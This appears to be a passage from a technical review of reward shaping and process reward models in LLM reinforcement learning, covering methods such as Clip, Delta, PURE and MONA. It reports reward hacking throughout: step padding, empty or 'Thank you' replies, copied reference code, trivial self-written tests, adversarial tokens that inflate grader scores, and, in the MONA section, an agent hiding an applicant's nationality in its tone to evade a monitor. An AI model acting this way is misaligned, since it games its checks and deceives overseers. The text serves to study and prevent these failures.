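$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here γ is the discount factor of the original task. They proved that a policy is optimal with the added rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. This holds for any function Φ of the state, even a misleading one.

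Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the rewards over an episode of N steps. If U is the original discounted total, the new total is

$$U_\Phi = U + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. The starting potential Φ(s_0) doesn't depend on the policy's choices, and for a language model it depends only on the prompt. The final potential Φ(s_N) does depend on those choices, so it has to be zero wherever an episode ends.

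In Grześ's example of what happens otherwise, an agent chooses between a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for reaching the worthless goal and 100 + 10γ for reaching the good one, so it prefers the worthless goal whenever γ is above about 0.1.

The condition also applies to episodes that end at a time limit. When an answer reaches the token limit, its final potential must be zero, no matter how promising the unfinished text looked.

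Setting the final potential to zero subtracts, at the last step, whatever potential the solution has built up. All three solutions in the table above would then receive a total of −0.5, so any difference in their rewards would come from the answer checker. The total gain in the table does not meet this condition because it keeps the last score, which adds the PRM's rating of the finished solution to the reward.

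Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task unless we assume something about that task's rewards and transitions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this to rewards that a language model writes for another agent. It notes that a repeated bonus can favour longer trajectories, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectory is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover Text2Reward and Eureka, two well-known systems of this kind. It recommends that designers either use potentials or justify the need for a more general reward.

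### What neutral rewards can and cannot do

The guarantee also limits how much shaping can help. Suppose γ is 1 and the training method credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. If the end reward is R, the shaped rewards from step t onwards add up to

$$R - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential is therefore only a baseline. A good potential reduces noise as much as a critic with λ = 1, but it is no better than the end reward at distinguishing a helpful step from a harmful one at the same point.

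Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a similar equivalence for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the future reward for every action in every state. Adding shaping rewards leads to exactly the same updates as leaving them out and raising the initial estimates by Φ. Shaping therefore gives the learner a better or worse starting guess, which later experience overwrites.

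A bad guess can make learning very slow, even though the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. They set Φ to the value function of the best policy in a 25-by-25 maze-like grid, so that every optimal move earned zero and every other move earned less. The agent learned quickly with initial estimates of 0.01, but with estimates of 1 or −1 it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action before the good ones stood out, while starting at −1 made any action it happened to try early look better than the untried ones.

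The theorem allows Φ to change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, so engineers can keep improving the model that supplies it. But the guarantee no longer holds if the method credits each step only with its immediate reward, as the image methods that train on gains do. Training then favors steps that raise the potential immediately, without counting later drops in potential against them.

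### Redistributing the end reward

RUDDER, a 2018 method for tasks with long-delayed rewards, moves the final reward to earlier steps instead of adding to it. A recurrent network processes the trajectory and predicts the final reward after each step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes the total equal the actual final reward.

If the network predicted the true values in the algebra problem from the first section, the three stretches would receive their advantages, +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1, as rewards. RUDDER also adds the starting value of 0.5 to the first stretch's reward, so the three rewards sum to the final reward of 0. Apart from that added 0.5, potential-based shaping would produce the same rewards with the prediction as the potential.

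RUDDER instead uses the step scores as rewards. If the return predictions behind them are exact, a step's later rewards average to zero, so its immediate reward captures all of its credit. Using only that reward removes most of the noise of a delayed reward. If the predictions are wrong, the immediate reward has the same bias as a one-step advantage from an inaccurate critic.

### Process rewards in mathematical training

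In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested simply adding PRM scores to the end reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, at most 1. The PRM had learned from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd.

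The model soon wrote many more steps, and its accuracy collapsed. One answer about a number sequence began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and ended with steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The PRM correctly rated these last steps as poor, but their scores were still positive, so each one raised the answer's total, which reached 146.42 points. At 0.15 points each, 34 such steps add more reward than a correct answer does.

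To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to a correct solution or repeated one of its steps. The padded versions received far more reward than the original. Dividing the scores by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed penalty did not reliably solve the problem, since some kinds of repetition still received more reward than the correct solution.

They then proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, is unrelated to the clipping in PPO. It subtracts a threshold η from each score p_k and replaces any positive result with zero:

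$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Extra steps can never raise a solution's total. With a threshold of 0.7, the concise solution from the start of this section gets 0 and the padded one gets −1.

The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the score of the next step, which is the reverse of a gain. For a solution with K steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & k < K-1\\ p_k & k = K-1\\ 0 & k = K\end{cases}$$

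PPO credits each step with later rewards as well as its own, and the PRM rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k. Each step except the last is therefore credited with its own score and the end reward, but no other step's score, so the method doesn't reward a fall in quality, though it may look as if it would. Over the whole solution, the PRM adds only the first step's score, so padding can't raise the total.

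Delta still leaves a small incentive to pad the answer with filler steps. A filler step gets credit for its own positive score, while finishing the answer at that point earns only the end reward. The filler also lowers the reward of the step before it, but the update for the filler does not include earlier rewards. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because it leaves no score above zero.

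The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems solved when the model either always picks its most likely token or samples tokens at random. For models whose accuracy collapsed, it gives results from the stated epoch (one full pass through the training problems). The other trained models completed five epochs.

| Reward | Most likely tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
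| Final answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| With normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| With Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little to what the answer checker already provided. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, Clip and Delta together changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with training on final answers alone, when the models always chose the most likely token. When they sampled tokens randomly, accuracy improved by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The consistent gains with sampling suggest a real benefit, but a small one for the work of training and running a PRM.

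### PURE

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself. When people use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often compare the lowest step scores, but reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. If step w has the lowest score r_w, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

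$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

When the temperature T is small, the worst step gets nearly all the weight, and the total is close to the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found that 0.1 worked best.

Suppose a solution has a good step, a wrong step and another good step. The PRM in PURE can give negative scores, so suppose it gives the wrong step −0.5.

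| Step score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under the sum, the wrong step gets positive credit because a good step follows it. Under the minimum, the wrong step gets −0.5, and so does the correct first step, on the grounds that it led to the mistake. This is no worse than an end reward, which also penalizes the correct steps of a failed solution.

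Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. They then trained three versions of each of three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version learned only from checked final answers, another only from the PRM, and the third from the PRM on all the problems and checked answers on a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Checked answers only | PRM only | PRM and 10% checked |
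|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With summed step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, with or without checked answers. By training step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, well below that of the untrained model. With the minimum step score, training was stable for more than 200 training steps. The versions that used the PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps needed with checked answers alone. This saving doesn't account for the human labels used to train the PRM.

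The comparison between sum and minimum is convincing because the difference is large. The benefit of combining the PRM with checked answers is less certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where the combination scored 82.5% and each signal alone scored 60%. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0 for the combination, 45.4 for the PRM alone and 45.3 for checked answers alone. On the other two models, the combination still leads by about 2.5 points or more without AMC23.

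The scores also come from the best saved version of each model. This matters most for the PRM-only runs, because all of them eventually failed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM reward suddenly rose at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a reply with no mathematics contains no wrong step. Checking a tenth of the answers prevented this failure.

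A different failure came from the baseline, the average step reward of the other answers, which was subtracted from every step. If that average is 0.1, an answer with three steps loses 0.3 in total and one with ten steps loses 1.0, even if both had the same lowest score. The PRM split answers into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into a single step. PURE avoids this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

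Checking answers did not prevent every collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM on Qwen2.5-7B, training failed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. They tried withholding the reward from answers that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

### Applying shaping theory to PRMs

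The minimum limits how much a PRM can add to the reward, but it can still change which answer is best. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted two methods from shaping theory to prevent this. They say they have proved that neither method changes the set of optimal policies.

The simpler one, GRM (generalized reward matching), subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its steps:

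$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F$$

If four steps have scores of +1, +1, −1 and +1, subtracting their average of 0.5 gives adjusted scores of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so the total reward for a solution is the same as without a PRM.

The other method, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), changes the PRM's scores only where they could keep right answers from ranking above wrong ones. It sets a reference level for the total PRM reward, raises the totals of right answers that fall below it, and lowers the totals of wrong answers that would otherwise score as high as right ones. With a reference level of 3 and an end reward of 1, every right answer gets at least 4 points and every wrong one gets less than 4.

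To test the methods, Forbes and colleagues used about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM dataset, in which each step has a label of +1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total reward. The table shows the share of all solutions in each category.

| Reward | Right, ranked top | Right, not top | Wrong, ranked top | Wrong, not top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
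| Sum of step labels and end reward | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With summed labels, most correct solutions ranked below the top, perhaps often because another correct solution had more steps. The 3.2% of solutions that were wrong but ranked top are more worrying. With Delta, this figure was 13.5%, but many of those solutions probably belong to questions with no correct solution in the dataset. Delta would usually have ranked a correct solution higher if there had been one, since only 0.6% of all solutions were correct but ranked below the top.

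The zeros for GRM follow directly from its formula and would appear in any dataset. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model with either method, and standard training may not preserve GRM's guarantee. If a method gives every step the solution's total reward, the adjusted scores add zero and the PRM has no effect. If it credits each step only with the rewards from that point on, as PPO does, the PRM's contribution to step t is

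$$\sum_{i\ge t}(F_i - \bar F) = (t-1)\,\bar F - \sum_{i<t}F_i$$

The last sum depends only on earlier steps, so it acts as a baseline. The remaining term rewards a high average score over the whole solution, and does so more strongly for later steps. Policy-gradient methods normally ignore the rewards before a step because the step can't affect them, but here a step can change the average that GRM subtracts from those rewards. A model trained this way could still learn to raise its PRM scores while getting fewer answers right.

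### Scale, normalization, discount and weight

When step scores are summed, adding a constant to each one can reverse the model's preference for long or short answers. Subtracting 0.7 from each score in the opening example lowers the concise solution's total from 2.7 to 0.6 and the padded solution's from 6.0 to −1.0. The model gains by adding steps when typical scores are positive and by stopping early when they are negative. Müller and Kudenko warn that such a shift can change the best policy in any task that ends. With potential-based shaping, adding a constant to Φ at every unfinished state does not have this effect.

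The scale of a potential matters too. Müller and Kudenko show that the reward for reaching the goal should exceed the potential just before it. If a right answer earns 1 and the potential before the last step is 4, the last step gets a reward of −3. Right answers still earn a higher total reward than wrong ones, but early in training the model may learn to avoid finishing.

Normalization can undo both kinds of protection. Gao and colleagues shifted and rescaled the step scores to a standard average and spread, and accuracy collapsed by the fifth epoch. Steps with above-average scores still earned positive rewards, so the model could still increase its total reward by repeating them. Rescaling also magnifies small differences. If nearly all steps score between 0.97 and 0.99, a difference of 0.01 may become as large as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

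*TACO* (2026) rewards an agent's tool calls with differences in potential, then normalises the rewards across a group, as GRPO does. Because of this normalisation, and because the potential only approximates the value function, the paper treats the shaping theorem as an argument for the form of the reward, not a guarantee for the whole method.

A discount factor below 1 limits how much padding can earn. If γ is 0.9 per step, an endless series of steps that score 0.6 is worth at most 6. But the same discount shrinks an end reward ten steps away to 35% of its size. It also distorts potential-based rewards, because a small improvement can earn a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko derive the condition for a rise of δ:

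$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.8, any rise smaller than about 0.008 produces a negative reward. Using γ = 1 avoids this, and it suits language models because their answers have a maximum length.

Step scores are easiest to weight against the end reward when their total is limited. If they can add between 0 and 1 point to an answer, an end reward of more than 1 ensures that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. When each step score is between 0 and 1, their minimum stays within this limit, but their sum can exceed any fixed end reward if a wrong answer has enough steps. The guarantee also requires an answer checker for every problem. In PURE's mixed training, nine tenths of the problems had no checker, which may be why doubling the PRM's weight was risky.

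*VeriGate* uses the PRM only when the answer checker gives every answer in a group the same result, which would leave ordinary GRPO with no training signal. Otherwise, the end reward alone determines the update, so there is no fixed weight to choose. In its experiments, the PRM's scores and the share of correct answers rose together, whereas a model trained on the PRM's scores alone wrote neatly structured solutions with basic errors. On problems that the model never solves, the PRM's scores still determine the whole update, and no correct answer is available to reveal the PRM's mistakes.

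## How step-level signals are exploited and how it shows

Scoring each step gives a model more chances to earn undeserved reward. Suppose a grader overrates 1% of the items it scores. If it scores only finished answers, 1% of answers get too much reward. If it scores 100 steps in every answer, about 63% of answers contain at least one overrated step. A trained grader also tends to overrate certain kinds of steps, and reinforcement learning makes those steps more common.

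A step grader also scores each step before the rest of the answer exists, so its score can't reflect whether a sensible plan will lead to a solution. This is why the PRM used by Cheng and colleagues gave high scores to replies that contained no mathematics.

A PRM usually stays fixed during training while the policy's writing changes with every update, so the policy also drifts away from the kind of text the PRM was trained on. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which larger reward models delayed the resulting decline in quality but did not prevent it. Learned graders of finished answers have the same problem, so this is an argument against learned graders in general more than against step scores.

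### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons DeepSeek gave in the original version of its report. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the PRM then needs retraining.

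In one experiment, *Athena* (2025) labeled steps as Math-Shepherd does, by having a model complete partial solutions and using the results. The model, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, recovered from mistakes so often that more than 98% of the steps counted as correct. Such labels may accurately describe the chance of success, but a grader can learn almost nothing from them about where the errors are.

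The objection about exploitation also applies to outcome-based reward models. In the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says that it avoided all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. It did use learned rewards for general questions, where no program can check the answer, including one that scored the helpfulness of the final summary. DeepSeek limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in that stage, because longer training on them could lead to exploitation.

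DeepSeek's experience is therefore better evidence against prolonged training on a learned grader than against dense signals. R1-Zero, an experimental version that received rewards only at the end of each response, learned to reason, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training.

### Testing process reward models with edits, attacks and training

Tiwari and colleagues examined whether PRMs check logic or recognize text that reads like good mathematics. They used two versions of the Skywork PRM, which predicts the chance of success, and a Qwen PRM, which looks for the first error. In the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions or their questions. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

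| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes in wording but responded inconsistently to changes in meaning. Skywork's small reaction to an unfounded assumption may be less of a fault than it seems, because Skywork predicts whether the final answer will be right, and an added remark that two numbers are both greater than 20 may not affect that answer. A solution to a different question, however, is almost certainly wrong, yet neither PRM's average score fell by more than about a third of a point when the question was swapped. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably detects a swapped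 question while Qwen largely fails to, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

In the second test, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The search used the PRM's gradient, which isn't available to a policy in training. Adding 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork PRM's score on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its score on eight AIME 2025 solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork PRM was much more robust, and its score on the 2025 solutions rose only from 0.32 to 0.38.

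The search failed against Qwen, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowered the scores of others. But even the best string of 100 tokens gave a score of 0.44, well below the 0.66 Qwen gave with no added tokens. Because the search did worse than leaving the text alone, its failure is only weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

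In a third test, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with PRM scores as the only reward. Qwen's PRM score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to reply, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and stop. As in PURE's failed runs, the reply contained no error for the PRM to penalize.

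With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the trained model wrote elaborate, faulty solutions and its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the original model. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much real improvement, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

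Rephrasing had hardly changed Skywork's scores in the first test. Training evidently produced a style that the PRM overrated and that was rare or absent in the ordinary solutions. A grader can therefore pass a test on existing text and still fail once a model learns to maximize the grader's score.

These results show that both PRMs are unsafe as the only reward, at least for a small model on problems it can hardly ever solve. They are weaker evidence about dense rewards. Tiwari and colleagues define the reward for a solution as a single number, which is the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen. If GRPO gave that number to every token, as it normally does, the policy received no dense signal. The problem would then be what the PRMs reward, and a learned grader of final answers might have failed in the same way.

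### The case for step-level signals

Models also exploit end rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents with tools cheat on their tasks. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, which sometimes tried to change a task's constraints. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, cheated in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero was also trained without the usual fine-tuning on example answers, so the end reward may not explain the whole difference.

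A lack of intermediate credit can encourage cheating. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, but an early, weaker version often copied the slow reference program instead of writing its own. When a model can't solve a task honestly, copied programs may be the only ones that earn any reward, and GRPO gives rare successes especially large advantages. A stronger starting model cheated less, but it still optimized the easy operations and left the important ones untouched until stricter checks gave such answers zero reward. Credit for honest partial work might also have helped, because training would have had something else to reinforce.

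Scoring each step can also make a faulty answer harder to pass off as a good one. Suppose a solution contains three wrong steps and a grader has a 10% chance of missing each. If the misses are independent and training uses the lowest score, the solution escapes detection one time in a thousand. The real protection is weaker because a grader's misses are usually correlated, and it disappears if training uses the sum of the scores instead of the lowest.

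In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the conversion from scores to rewards affects results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including their own, log(1 − h), where h is the estimated chance that a step is the first to go wrong. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 |
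| Logarithm of the ordinary PRM's score | 35.3 |
| PURE, without an answer checker | 42.2 |
| Answer checker only | 43.7 |
| 1 − h | 36.8 |
| log(1 − h) | 48.5 |
| log(1 − h) and answer checker | 49.7 |

The rewards 1 − h and log(1 − h) come from the same grader and are equally dense, but the model exploited only 1 − h. With that reward, its answers became much shorter, which is surprising because a positive reward for every step should encourage more steps. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's score led to the same failure, so the logarithm alone isn't enough to prevent it.

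The lead over the answer checker is less certain. Nearly half of it comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is four problems out of 30. The advantage of log(1 − h) over 1 − h is more convincing because it holds on all six benchmarks.

### Overoptimization in image models

The strongest claim that step-level credit reduces exploitation comes from image generation. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model overfits the final reward more easily when every denoising step receives the same score. Its method, TDPO, weights each step by the final reward minus a critic's prediction of it. The paper calls this difference a temporal reward, but the critic is only a baseline, as in DPOK, so it doesn't give the model a second score to exploit.

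To measure overoptimization, the TDPO team trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one reward and evaluated its images with another. They trained on aesthetic scores and tested with ImageReward, trained on HPSv2 and tested with PickScore, and trained on PickScore and tested with HPSv2. They plotted the test score against the training score to compare models at the same training reward, so a method that learns slowly doesn't look safer just because it has made less progress.

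At the same training reward, TDPO's pictures scored higher on the test measures than those from DDPO or AlignProp, which trains the generator directly on the reward's gradient. TDPO also scored higher on eight animals absent from training and on prompts such as "Four wolves in the park". At aesthetic scores of about 7, AlignProp's pictures all had the same painted style, while DDPO's were photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for a shark. TDPO produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds.

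TDPO updates the model separately for each denoising step, which makes 100 updates per round instead of DDPO's usual two. A control run of DDPO with 100 updates learned faster than ordinary DDPO but overoptimized more, so TDPO's advantage doesn't come from frequent updates alone. TDPO also averages each update over many pictures at the same denoising step, and the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from this grouping and how much from the critic.

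The critic seemed to affect overoptimization. A variant called TDPO-R resets the critic's active neurons, those that respond to its inputs, every ten rounds. This reduced overoptimization further and worked better than adding a KL penalty to TDPO. Resetting the inactive neurons, or all neurons, made overoptimization worse. Zhang and colleagues' tentative explanation is that active neurons overfit early training data while inactive ones limit overfitting. All runs used one random seed, and the test scores also came from learned models, which may share some of the training reward's faults.

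Later work confirms that overoptimization is common in image models but doesn't settle whether a critic reduces it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that models exploit a wide range of rewards by producing unrealistic pictures full of visual flaws. *NormGuard* (2026) lists excessive sharpness, colour bias and unnatural lighting as typical results. The remedies it reviews include larger reward models, rewards that detect unrealistic pictures, and limits on the size of model updates. None of these changes how credit is divided among steps.

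*Pref-GRPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to GRPO's normalization. If four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, the same as if they had scored 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The model then learns from differences too small to mean anything. Pref-GRPO instead compares pictures in pairs, which made training more stable without scoring individual denoising steps.

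With DenseGRPO, Deng and colleagues got higher rewards than with Flow-GRPO but lower picture quality on an independent measure. This doesn't contradict TDPO's results, because DenseGRPO changes the direction of the average update by ignoring later gains, while TDPO only subtracts a baseline. Deng and colleagues also compared finished models with different rewards, so their quality scores don't show which method would produce better pictures at the same reward.

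### Supervising the process for safety

The safety argument for process supervision holds even if learning is no faster. An outcome reward favours any method that gets the result, including methods people would reject if they saw or understood them. If people or trusted graders approve each step instead, a model should learn to work in ways its overseers understand. This matters most when a result looks good but is hard to check.

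Scoring each step does not by itself stop a model from exploiting the reward over several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so the model learns steps that both look good and lead to a high final reward. It may take a harmless-looking step because that step makes it possible to exploit the reward later. The paper calls this a multi-step reward hack if at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and none of them is enough alone.

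MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It credits each step only with its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be. In the notation of the policy gradient, the two approaches use these weights:

$$\Psi_t^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{i\ge t} r_i, \qquad \Psi_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

Here r_t^I is the immediate reward and r_t^A is the overseer's approval. The optimization is short-sighted, but the overseer can take the future into account when giving approval.

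Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward for passing those tests. Thorough tests earn 0.8 and lead to a program that earns 0.5. Trivial tests earn 0.7 and lead to a program that earns 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the thorough ones. MONA counts only the reward for the tests themselves, so it favours the thorough ones. Even if both sets of tests earned the same reward, the agent would have no incentive to choose the trivial set.

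Image methods that train only on immediate gains ignore later rewards, which is a source of bias. MONA introduces the same bias deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because nothing that happens after a step affects the reward for that step. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer who approves the current step.

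#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on writing tests and then code. They prompted the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. A second copy of Gemini judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent wrote correct but overly simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the result held across ten random seeds.

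In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality made many of its decisions wrong. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality had little effect.

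Pressure on a model's visible reasoning can change that reasoning without changing the model's behavior. In this case, though, the monitor's penalty was not necessary for the agent to hide nationality. The agent still hid it when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

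The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera saw the first box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, it needed to look further ahead to complete the task. Even when the approval had large errors, some planning distances were long enough to complete the task but too short to find the exploit.

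Approval must depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens after it. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried finishing each run with a frozen copy of the model and using the outcome as approval for the first step. The agent again hid the nationality in its tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. Rollouts like those in VinePPO and Math-Shepherd therefore cannot be used as the source of approval. They credit each step more precisely for its effect on the final reward, so if that reward is faulty, they also precisely credit steps that set up an exploit.

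#### What MONA costs

A MONA agent usually earns less of the measured reward than an ordinarily trained agent, which is a real loss where that reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its purpose would not have approved it, so MONA would probably not have learned it.

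The performance loss from MONA depends on the quality of the overseer's approval. If the overseer could state the exact value of each state under the best possible policy, MONA would find an optimal policy. If the approval reflects the values of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. These proofs assume perfect optimization and accurate values, which real overseers can't provide.

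MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step. A coding agent can still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, and a chatbot can still flatter its user. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Multi-step exploits also remain possible, since a step the overseer approves for good reasons may happen to enable one.

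The experiments were small and designed to contain an exploit. In another experiment, two agents bidding in a series of auctions never settled on collusion under ordinary reinforcement learning, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for systems capable enough that people might no longer notice their exploits, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

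### Warning signs

Changes in the number or length of steps are often the easiest sign of exploitation to notice. Models add steps when each one earns a positive reward, but they may also shrink an answer to a single vague sentence, as happened with the Qwen PRM. Length alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because R1-Zero's answers also grew longer as its accuracy rose. Engineers can plot the number of steps and the tokens per step separately for right and wrong answers. They can also repeat Gao and colleagues' test of adding an empty or duplicate step to a finished answer to see whether its total reward rises.

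Repetition is easy to measure automatically. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the log(1 − h) reward, use a repeat score based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or punctuation marks:

$$\text{repeat score} = \max_{n\in\{2,3\}}\left(1-\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}\right)$$

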